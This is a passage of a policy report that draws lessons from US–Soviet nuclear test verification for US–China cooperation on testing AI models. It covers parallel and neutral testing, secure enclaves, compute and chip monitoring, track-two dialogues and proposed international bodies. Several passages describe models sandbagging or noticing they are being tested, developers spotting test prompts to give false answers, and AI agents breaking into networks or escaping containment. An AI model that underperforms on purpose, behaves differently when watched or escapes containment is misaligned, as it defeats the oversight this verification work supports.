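Meanwhile, seismologists from many countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, were working together in Geneva. In 1976 the disarmament conference there created a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake and explosion data. The group did not judge whether anyone had broken a treaty. It held its first full technical trial in 1984. In that trial, countries mainly exchanged measurements taken from their recordings. In 1986 the conference agreed to exchange more detailed data by satellite, and the group ran larger trials in 1991 and from 1995. The trials allowed participants to find missing data and incompatible procedures before a treaty depended on them.

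A private organisation got scientists to the test sites before the US government did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near the main test site in each country. American and Soviet scientists would run them together and publish the data. The Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing from August 1985 to February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record. In September 1987 the scientists instead used chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons, whose sizes they knew exactly. One station clearly detected a 10-ton blast from 255 kilometres away.

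The governments followed within about a year. In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed that each side measure an explosion at the other's site, using both seismic waves and an American on-site method called CORRTEX. Teams visited the two sites in January 1988. The Joint Verification Experiment took place in Nevada that August and in Kazakhstan that September.

For CORRTEX, technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the shaft that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how quickly the intact part gets shorter. A larger explosion crushes the cable faster. The method is accurate to a factor of about 1.3, but an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb can change the estimated yield by 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

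The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX at every test above 50 kilotons, which would have required foreign technicians on site. The Office of Technology Assessment saw no need to keep using the method once a series of explosions had been used to calibrate the site. Seismic stations could then measure tests from a distance with about the same accuracy, and could also monitor smaller tests, for which CORRTEX was of little use.

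### What the experiment settled

Neither government published the yields, but the New York Times reported that the American and Soviet on-site measurements of the Kazakhstan explosion were 115 and 122 kilotons. According to *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991), these figures matched estimates from formulas that independent seismologists had corrected for the difference in rock. With Nevada's uncorrected constants, the estimate for an explosion of that size would have been roughly 375 kilotons.

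Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, then recalculated the older tests. He estimated that only five explosions at the site between 1976 and mid-1988 were above the 150-kiloton limit, the largest at 170 kilotons. He concluded that every test was consistent with Soviet compliance. He could not rule out that the Soviet Union had sometimes exceeded the limit by 10% or less, because even the improved method wasn't that precise. An excess that small would have had little military significance, but it could still have been considered a legal violation.

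Soviet scientists had also begun to publish the yields of tests from before the treaty, and these figures became much more useful once an outsider could check them. Sykes compared them with a formula he had built from explosions elsewhere in the world and found that they fitted it. For two tests that the scientists put at 165 and 140 kilotons, he calculated 154 and 138.

Sykes's analysis also suggests why governments like to keep yields secret. By measuring compliance more accurately, he learned something about the weapons. Three unusually large tests in 1972 and 1973 matched the likely size of warheads that the Soviet Union later put on a new submarine missile and a new intermediate-range missile.

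The US Senate consented to the 1974 treaty on 25 September 1990, after the two governments had negotiated much more extensive verification rules. Better measurements had removed one obstacle to a stricter treaty, but the US government still wanted to test weapons. Van der Vink and Paine report that the administration of George H. W. Bush wanted an indefinite period of experience with the new rules before it would consider further limits on testing.

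The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 finally covered underground tests of any size. Its monitoring system, with a planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories, detects waves in the ground, oceans and air, as well as radioactive particles. The system's designers drew on the trials of the Group of Scientific Experts. Every participating country can receive the data, so a government doesn't have to rely on American or Russian claims.

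Before the system existed, some seismologists feared that mining would swamp it with false alarms. Industrial countries set off thousands of large chemical blasts a year, and the Kazakhstan formula predicted that many would produce signals resembling small nuclear tests. The actual number of such signals was about a hundred times lower than predicted. Khalturin and colleagues explain that miners usually fire many small charges in sequence, which produces much weaker waves than one large charge. Officials worried about false alarms from an AI incident channel might also learn more from a trial period than from another estimate.

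No monitoring network can detect every tiny explosion, but the Office of Technology Assessment argued that a complete ban could still be worth having if its benefits outweighed the harm from tests too small to detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has still not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its monitoring system is nevertheless working and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

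### What AI negotiators could copy

Scientific cooperation can start long before a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts began twenty years before the treaty that used its work, and the private stations came about two years before the official experiment. But scientists can't settle everything in advance. The experts of 1958 agreed on a network before they had enough data, and their governments soon argued over whether to reopen those conclusions. An early agreement on AI tests should therefore specify when the testers will revise it.

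The 1974 treaty set a numerical limit immediately but postponed the measurements that would show whether a country was keeping to it. The United States then accused the Soviet Union of a violation before either side had calibrated the other's test site. American and Chinese testers could avoid a similar mistake by running their tests on the same open model before they compare results on different ones. In 2024 the American and British institutes got different scores for the same model because they had instructed it differently. If each had tested only its own country's model, they could easily have mistaken the gap for a difference between the models.

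*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the Cold War precedent "instructive" though "not completely analogous". It cites American and Soviet work on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and missile data, and suggests that the United States and China could exchange ways of testing whether models help with biological or chemical weapons. Exchanging methods would help, but the nuclear case supports a somewhat more demanding proposal. The Joint Verification Experiment was persuasive because both sides measured the same explosion.

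The Office of Technology Assessment thought that lowering the limit in stages would make a stricter treaty easier to verify, though it did not say whether governments should restrict testing further. The countries could start, for example, with a limit of 10 kilotons, which they could already monitor well, while building a network to monitor a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons. They would lower the limit only after the network had proved reliable. For AI, that would mean starting with tests of hacking ability and leaving loss of control until evaluators have better ways to measure it.

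### Where the analogy breaks down

A country that tests a nuclear weapon underground can't stop the seismic waves from crossing its borders, but a company can train a model that writes excellent malware and keep it on its own servers without producing any signal that a foreign government could recognise. A data centre's electricity use and heat reveal roughly how much computing a company does, but not what its models can do.

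Yield is also a much simpler quantity than capability. Scientists define a kiloton as 10¹² calories of energy, although the United States and the Soviet Union may have differed slightly over which energy to count. An explosion's yield doesn't depend on the seismologist's skill, whereas a model's score depends heavily on elicitation, and poor elicitation nearly always makes the model look weaker than it is.

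Hiding what an AI model can do is probably cheaper than hiding a nuclear test. Setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, known as full decoupling, can make its low-frequency seismic waves 70 times smaller. But the tester has to build an enormous cavity without anyone noticing, and the Office of Technology Assessment did not consider this feasible above 10 kilotons. An AI developer might spend far less to train a model to hold back in tests, and might find this easier with a stronger model. Evaluators need ways to check models that don't depend on the developer's honesty, and those methods are much less mature than seismology was in 1988.

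The United States and the Soviet Union owned their bombs and test sites, so they could decide to invite each other to the sites. Private companies own the leading American models. The US government could ask Anthropic or OpenAI to take part in a joint experiment, but the company would be risking its own trade secrets, and Chinese companies would have similar worries.

The hardest difference to overcome is how quickly AI models change. Rock stays the same for millions of years, so a measurement in 1988 could help Sykes judge a test from 1979. A calibration of AI tests might be out of date within months, because new models can use tools and computing budgets in ways the old ones couldn't. The United States and the Soviet Union took 14 years to get from a limit on yields to a joint measurement. American and Chinese testers would need permanent arrangements, because they would have to repeat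 their calibration with nearly every generation of models.

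## Testing and verification without giving away secrets

Each new calibration would risk exposing secrets. A realistic test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is also a partial guide to making one, and a rival who sees the score learns what the model can do.

*Topics for Track IIs*, an IAPS brief by Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, describes risks in track-two dialogues, which are talks between experts who don't speak for their governments. The experts might spread information about how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal how capable their own country's systems are. Guest and Williams still suggest many topics for these talks, including red lines, lessons from regulation and even technical details of tests for whether a model can evade oversight.

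### What testers can safely exchange

Terms, reporting formats and statistical methods are the easiest to share because they mostly describe what both sides already know. The table sorts the main materials by how much sharing them would reveal.

| Material | Example | What the rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | A definition of "loss of control" | Almost nothing |
| Reporting formats | A form listing the model version, number of attempts and rule for success | Almost nothing |
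| Statistical methods | A formula for the margin of error | Almost nothing |
| Harmless stand-in tasks | Planning an experiment on a harmless bacterium | Little, though a developer could train a model on them |
| Elicitation techniques | Prompts and tools that raise a model's score | Better performance from its own models |
| Specialist biological data | Unpublished details of how a pathogen spreads | Knowledge useful for a weapon |
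| Model weights | The file that makes up the model | The model itself |

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) similarly proposes that the United States and China compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave. He says they should not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

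Elicitation techniques, which testers use to draw out a model's performance, are the hardest item to classify as safe or unsafe to share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by more than 100 contributors, recommends that every evaluation report document these techniques. Bucknall and colleagues warn that sharing them can directly improve a rival's models. They give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Testers found that this instruction raised scores on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some models.

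Testers could partly meet the needs for both verification and secrecy by reporting the computing budget, the number of attempts and the types of tools used, but withholding the prompts. The other side could then judge how hard the testers had tried but couldn't repeat the test exactly. For harmless tasks, the two sides could share everything, including working code.

### Parallel tests at home

The least intrusive way to compare models is for each country to test its own. The two governments first agree on the tasks, the number of attempts, the computing budget and what counts as a success. Each then runs the tasks on a model from one of its own companies and announces the score. Neither hands over weights or secret prompts. Allied institutes have run parallel tests since 2024, so the method is ready to use, but each government would have to trust that the other had followed the protocol.

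Suppose State A and State B each run 100 shared hacking tasks. State A reports that its model solved 40%, and State B reports 55%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. The 15-point gap is a little over twice that, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 29 points. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

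In many sets, the tasks are less independent than they look. If the 100 tasks were 20 groups of five near-copies, and a model always solved either all or none of the tasks in a group, the standard error would be about 16 points. The two governments could then learn very little from the gap.

They could compare the models more precisely by publishing each model's result on every task. Suppose both models solved the same 35 tasks, State A's model alone solved 5 more, and State B's alone solved 20 more. The standard error would fall below 5 points, because the luck of which tasks each model was given would no longer affect the comparison. But each government would also learn which attacks the other's model could carry out.

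With 10,000 independent tasks, the standard error would be under one point and the gap would be real, but the governments still wouldn't know what caused it. The two models may be identical, and State B may have let its model try each task twice. If, out of every 100 tasks, each model always solves 10, solves 60 half the time and never solves the other 30, its expected score is 10 + 30 = 40% with one attempt per task and 10 + 45 = 55% with two.

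Agreeing on the number of attempts would remove that difference, but one team could still write better prompts or build better tools. State A might also have trained its model to fail some tasks, or left some successes out of its report. State B might have trained its model on the shared tasks to make it look stronger than it was. Using more tasks would give a more precise measure of the gap between the reported scores, but it would not show which of these had happened.

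The governments could agree on a template and generate new tasks from it on the day of the test, which would make it harder to train for the test. To rule out false reporting, however, someone other than the model's owner has to observe the test, much as American and Soviet scientists both measured the same nuclear explosions in 1988.

### A neutral tester

Both governments could ask an institute in a third country, such as Singapore, to test the two models. The institute would choose the tasks, give both models the same tools and budget, and have a second team check the grading. It would then send the scores to both governments, so State A could no longer report 55 successes as 40.

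The institute would need access to the models, though. If it sent its questions over the internet to a model on the developer's computers, the weights would stay on those computers, but the developer could read the questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a dishonest developer could identify a test from the prompts or the testers' internet address and give false answers.

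If the developer instead gave the institute a copy of the weights, the questions would stay secret. But the institute would then hold two of the most valuable files in the world, and spies from both countries and elsewhere would try to steal them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that even in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, the testers may struggle to confirm that a state has sent the right model and not, for example, last year's.

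A neutral tester can't rule out sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test) either. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the results couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it had the aims its developer intended. Anthropic was cooperating, so a tester would be in a worse position with a government that wanted to hide something.

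Outside evaluators already do this kind of work for developers, but the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls the auditing field "developing but still immature". A neutral institute could start with open models, which it can download without holding anyone's secrets. It would need far stronger security, and much more trust from both governments, before either let it hold a closed model.

### Sealed computing

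Computer scientists would like to make tests of AI models "double-blind", so that the evaluator can't read the model and the developer can't read the questions. They can do much of this with a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted while a program uses it. Even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read the data.

In a test between State A and State B, officials from both sides could first inspect and approve the test program. State A's developer would then load the encrypted model into the enclave, and State B's testers would load the encrypted questions. The enclave would run the program and release the score, with a digital certificate showing that it ran only the approved program. The two governments could agree to release even less, such as only whether the score was above 50%.

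*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied the model, and UK AISI supplied the test code and a set of biology questions. Anthropic could see the code but not the questions, and UK AISI couldn't see the model's weights. Once both sides had loaded their files, the test took less than two hours.

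Neither side had a real secret to protect, because the model was GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and the questions were also public. The trial showed that the procedure works between partners who want it to succeed, but not that it would withstand an attack by an intelligence agency. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports a prototype that ran typical benchmarks on the more recent Llama 3.1. The system would also publish certified results in a public register, so that customers could check whether they were using the model that had passed.

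Customers and foreign governments need evidence that the tested model is the one in public use, because a certificate for one file doesn't cover any other. If State A's company also ran its public service inside enclaves, the hardware could confirm that the weights there matched the tested ones. Even then, State A might have a stronger model that it had never put on sale, and a model trained by its developer to underperform on tests would also do so inside the enclave.

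*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the technical methods "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations", but doubts that existing hardware is secure enough for rival states. A question-and-answer test is a basic evaluation. A test in which an agent spends hours attacking a simulated network is much harder to run in a sealed environment, because the agent needs many tools and all of them must be inside it.

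The chip is a more serious problem. Chinese officials would have to believe that a chip from an American company contained no hidden way for American intelligence to read their model, and American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A software update also can't fix a chip that has been sabotaged in this way.

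### Checks on chips and data centres

Governments could also check how much computing power a country uses, which would help them find undeclared models. Rivals can count chips more easily than they can judge intentions. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former US diplomat Kimmel points to a 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to hack companies for commercial advantage. The agreement was short-lived and unenforceable, and neither government trusted the other to decide what a hacker had intended.

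Under a computing agreement, each country would declare its large data centres and what they had been used for. Inspectors would then check whether the declared work accounted for all the computing at those sites, and look for undeclared sites. If State A said it had trained its best model with 10²⁵ operations, but its data centres had performed 10²⁶, State B would ask what the other nine-tenths had been for.

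The methods vary widely in readiness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, outline six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. They expect that, without much more engineering work, a determined state could get around the chip-based methods and monitoring devices.

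| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters | That a site is doing a great deal of computing | Usable now, but can't tell AI training from a climate simulation |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job is AI training | 95% accurate in cooperative conditions, but not systematically tested against evasion |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to become widespread |
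| Network taps | Whether the owner has declared the work truthfully | At the design stage |
| Satellites | Where large data centres are | Usable now for large sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | False declarations and hidden sites | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

Cankaya and colleagues designed a network tap that doesn't require a chip both sides trust. The device sits on the cables between a data centre's computers and the outside world, and calculates a hash of each passing message. A hash is a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the message. The foreign inspector keeps the hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the messages. The device also splits the light in the inspector's cable, so the owner can confirm that only hashes are leaving.

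Later the inspector picks some hashes at random. The owner has to send the matching messages to a secure facility, which repeats the computation without showing the inspector what the messages contain. If a share *f* of the records is false, *k* random checks will catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, the inspector has about a 96% chance of catching an owner who has falsified one record in a thousand.

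A small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration in a few months, according to Cankaya and colleagues. Other engineers would still have to build the secure facility and find a way to repeat AI computations exactly. The tap is meant to stop the owner from getting the results of secret computing out of the building unnoticed, but it doesn't prevent the computing itself. It works only if inspectors can rule out other cables and hidden transmitters.

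Finding undeclared sites may be harder still. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reference point in South Korea's rules. A site just too small for satellites to detect reliably could therefore train a model using that much computation in under a year.

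Other records can narrow the search. Epoch AI, which looked only for large, visible sites, has located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. New chips are easier to track because only a handful of companies make the essential parts. But if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing, a country could hide the work in smaller buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks do.

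All these checks reveal something to the rival. Power readings suggest how hard a company is working on its next model, and an inspector counting chips may also notice how the guards protect them. The checks can't explain the difference between 40% and 55%, and they miss small-scale use. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that a trained frontier model might be dangerous even when run on far fewer chips.

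### Research that rivals can do together

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluations, though they don't advise against working on the harder areas.

Verification research mostly develops ways to confirm claims that a developer has already made, so it need not reveal new ways to improve a model. The main danger is that one side could hide a flaw in a verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them. Protocols carry even less technical risk, but governments may try to write them to favour their own companies.

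Shared infrastructure ranges from harmless testing software to a large computing cluster, which a partner could use to build something dangerous. Joint evaluations can expose both national secrets and techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities. A test of whether a model could attack the power grid, for example, may require detailed knowledge of the grid's weaknesses. Tests for false or biased answers are much less sensitive.

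Some people object that safety research can speed up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers treat this as a safety technique, but it also improves the model's performance. Evaluations can have the same effect, because a developer who wants a model that writes malware can use a good malware test to measure progress.

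Bucknall and colleagues answer that the risk depends on the project. A method for proving how much computing a company used does little to make its next model smarter. Guest and Williams likewise recommend work that has little effect on capability, such as ways to detect unusual behaviour or to keep AI systems safe when they interact. If a project would advance dangerous capabilities, that may also be a reason for one country not to do it alone. These answers are convincing for verification and protocols but weaker for elicitation.

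Many researchers accept the case for sharing, as the two Singapore meetings show. The first, in April 2025, had more than 100 participants from 11 countries and produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The second took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, a few days after Trump left Beijing, with participants from 13 countries. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Andrew Yao sat on its steering committee with Yoshua Bengio. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

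The 2026 Singapore Consensus compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. Its "areas of mutual interest" are research topics on which developers can share work without losing much competitive advantage, including risk thresholds, some evaluations and some verification methods. This is a slightly more optimistic view of evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues take. The document sets research priorities but does not commit anyone to share anything. Officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes contributed, but the list of contributors includes nobody from CAISI.

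### The conversations that continued without governments

Private contacts between American and Chinese experts continued during the two-year gap in official talks. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, reports twelve rounds of a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since October 2019. Private foundations fund the dialogue, so neither government can end it by cutting its funding.

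The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The participants published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It can help an official notice when a Chinese colleague means something different by "autonomy", though it doesn't require the two countries to use the same definitions. A glossary of this kind would be an easy first step towards a common testing protocol.

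The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are more technical, have brought together leading scientists from China and the West five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five red lines for AI, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. In July 2025, they met in Shanghai to discuss deception by AI systems. According to Kimmel, Concordia AI counts 12 track-two dialogues between China and the West.

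It is hard to say how much these meetings have influenced governments. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, participants wrote that they had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly. Biden and Xi endorsed official talks in 2023, but they had other reasons too. Li argues that the research rarely reaches policymakers. In Washington, the experts who attend the dialogues have little contact with those who brief Congress on competition with China. Chinese researchers are closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes foreigners wonder whether they are speaking for themselves. Li suggests appointing people to carry results from the dialogues to NIST and its Chinese counterpart.

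Before the September summit, Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in track-two work or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics. The topics drew on Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, which looked for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese documents. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The track-two group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The poll is only a rough guide because it covered just 13 people, mostly from Kimmel's own contacts.

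One of the topics Kimmel ranked highest for feasibility and importance combined was the danger that AI could help someone build chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons. Officials discussing this danger could begin with definitions, warning signs and harmless stand-in tasks, without sharing the real test questions.

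## Proposals for a standing international body on AI risk

Officials and experts can drop any of these topics when relations worsen or funding runs out. A standing international body, with its own staff and budget, might keep working when governments quarrel. China has founded one, and about 400 scientists have asked for another. Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on common rules. Only the Chinese organisation is backed by a treaty, and its functions do not include testing AI models.

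### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement a year later, along with representatives of 28 other countries. By November 2026, China counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

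SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 countries. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, and nearly all are in Asia, Africa or Latin America. India is not on the list, nor is any member of the European Union or the G7, the group of seven rich democracies.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the treaty article by article. The treaty confines the organisation to civilian AI. Members are to coordinate their technical standards and rules, help one another build up expertise, support open-source software, and match countries that need AI with countries that supply it. Addressing AI risks is one of the organisation's stated purposes, but none of the functions Magliveras lists involves inspecting a company or recording incidents. The organisation's staff could download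 an open Chinese model, as anyone can, but would have no special access to a closed one.

A council of all the members makes the decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. The council needs two-thirds of its members present to meet. It tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26 countries, and if all of them voted, 18 could pass a decision. China could therefore lose a vote. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters in Shanghai and supplying much of the technology. *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without any official authority.

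Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into classes. The organisation can also accept money from companies and individuals if the council approves and the money doesn't distort its aims. If a Chinese AI company offered to pay for work on safety standards, for example, the council would have to decide whether the payment would give the company influence over those standards.

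The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Magliveras worries that the organisation could start work with very few members. With three members, two could hold a meeting and take decisions for all of them. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026), and Russia's government had accepted it by 18 November (Vesti, 2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

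At the July conference, Xi Jinping also urged countries to set up technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to Xiao. The treaty's functions don't include these tasks, though one would expect them of a body concerned with AI risk. The council may create working groups, so members could still agree to warn one another when an AI agent breaks into a network. They would have trouble getting the information, because American developers have disclosed most of the known incidents and the United States is not a member.

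### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter asking for an international body to oversee the most advanced AI systems capable of hacking. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI. Bengio made this recommendation outside the UN's scientific panel, which he co-chairs. He had said in July that recommendations would politicise the panel's work.

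The body's two main tasks would be to set standards for containment (the measures that keep a model inside its test environment) and to keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), an Azerbaijani account of a Reuters story. The scientists want frontier models to be subject to independent oversight and, at first, air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from outside networks. They want developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work out a more formal system.

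An air gap would have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Australia's Medicare portal, because the agents reached both targets over the internet. It would also make some training harder. A developer who wants an agent to book flights would have to build imitation airline websites, and the agent might fail on the real ones. The protection ends when customers connect the finished model to their own systems.

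The registry would let researchers everywhere compare many incidents and look for common causes. The planned US–China channel can't do this, because each notice informs one government about one event. The scientists think the registry should eventually be public. Some delay makes sense, since an entry that explains how an agent got into a hospital's computers would also show hackers how to get in until the hospital has fixed the flaw. If developers also reported how many runs had passed without trouble, researchers could work out how often escapes happen.

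The scientists argue that voluntary commitments are not enough, and Report contrasts their proposal with the accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September, which has no formal means of enforcement. An international body can't usually fine a company in California, so it would depend on national laws to make developers report. The United States has no such federal law. The European Union has its AI Act, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters four days before the letter that the act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The act may give Europe the legal powers it needs, but European regulators can't easily watch a model that is still in training in the United States, as the Medicare model was.

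### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain's plan would require less of governments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" and draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for developing frontier AI. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that this will be the main focus when Britain chairs the G20.

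The United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives it a great advantage over WAICO. Its members have also agreed on AI principles before. In 2019, with Trump and Xi among the leaders present, they endorsed a set that was short, general and not binding.

Standards would be harder to agree on. Every G20 government could probably accept the principle that developers should test dangerous models before releasing them, but a standard would have to specify which models to test, which tests to use, how many attempts to make, and what score should delay a release. The allied institutes needed several rounds of joint exercises to agree on much narrower points of method, and they didn't have to decide how anyone should respond to a bad result.

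The G20 has no permanent staff who could check whether members kept to the standards, and no budget of its own to hire any. The country holding the presidency organises the work for a year, then hands over to the next. Leaders adopt their declarations by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the text. Britain could lend its AI Security Institute to the effort, but the institute's access to the best American models depends on the US government allowing it, so China may not see Britain as an impartial broker.

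### An inspectorate for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for people who want a body with real powers. It sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that governments aren't secretly diverting material to weapons. In 2023, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested a similar agency for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power.

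Much of nuclear inspectors' work is bookkeeping. They take the amount of plutonium at a plant at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they find. An AI inspectorate could do the same with chips. If a data centre began the year with 100,000 advanced chips, received 20,000 and scrapped 5,000, inspectors should find 115,000. If they found 114,000, they would ask where the other 1,000 had gone.

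They would also need to know how many missing chips matter. The atomic agency treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. On the assumptions used earlier for hidden data centres, 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, so 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years. A loss of that size would not be urgent, at least until better algorithms reduced the computing that a dangerous model requires. Unlike the plutonium threshold, a chip threshold would therefore need revising as algorithms improved.

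Advocates of an AI inspectorate can cite North Korea, where International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors used their right of entry to take samples in 1992 and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Critics can reply that North Korea still went on to build the bomb, and that Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. Governments responded by strengthening inspection rights, but an AI inspectorate would face the same problem with undeclared data centres.

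Critics have two stronger arguments. The first is that a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from the owner's stock. Inspectors who count chips would not detect the copying. The inspectorate would therefore be better at detecting new training than at controlling models that already exist.

The other argument is about which countries would be inspected. The atomic agency mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China already have them, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites they have offered. An AI inspectorate would have to concentrate on these two countries, since they have most of the computing power and nearly all the frontier developers. The United States has let Soviet and Russian inspectors count missiles and warheads at its bases under arms control treaties,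 but China has never accepted anything comparable for its nuclear weapons.

*Article III* of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the most detailed text for such a body. The website accompanies a 2025 book about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think the alternative is extinction. The article would create an International Superintelligence Agency to verify that countries were keeping to the treaty. A conference of all member countries would set policy, control the budget and elect an executive council, which would report compliance matters back to the conference. The agency would also have a technical secretariat. These three organs have the same names as those of the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons. That organisation is a closer precedent than the IAEA in that the chemical weapons ban applies equally to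 the great powers, and both the United States and China let inspectors in.

Most governments don't accept the book's premise, which would justify intrusive inspections, so they would weigh the burden of inspections against more ordinary dangers such as cyberattacks. An inspectorate could still start smaller, by counting chips at declared data centres without inspecting the models. This would require less secret information from companies and rely on methods that already partly exist.

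### A shared laboratory

A different approach is to model the body on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded CERN in the 1950s because none could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone. A "CERN for AI" would bring scientists from many countries to work on the same computers.

People who call for a "CERN for AI" want very different things. The scientist Gary Marcus called for something similar in 2017 to speed up progress in teaching machines to read, while others want a laboratory devoted to safety. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds no consistent view of the laboratory's form, function or purpose and sorts the proposals into five concepts. It suggests judging them with Porter's five forces, a method companies use before entering a market to assess pressure from existing competitors,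 newcomers, substitutes, suppliers and customers.

Applying the method to a safety laboratory reveals several problems. The laboratory would have to buy its chips from very few suppliers and compete for researchers with companies that can pay far more. Its customers, the member governments, could read the free reports of the American and British testers instead. Private companies could also build larger facilities than the laboratory's, a problem CERN never faced with its accelerators.

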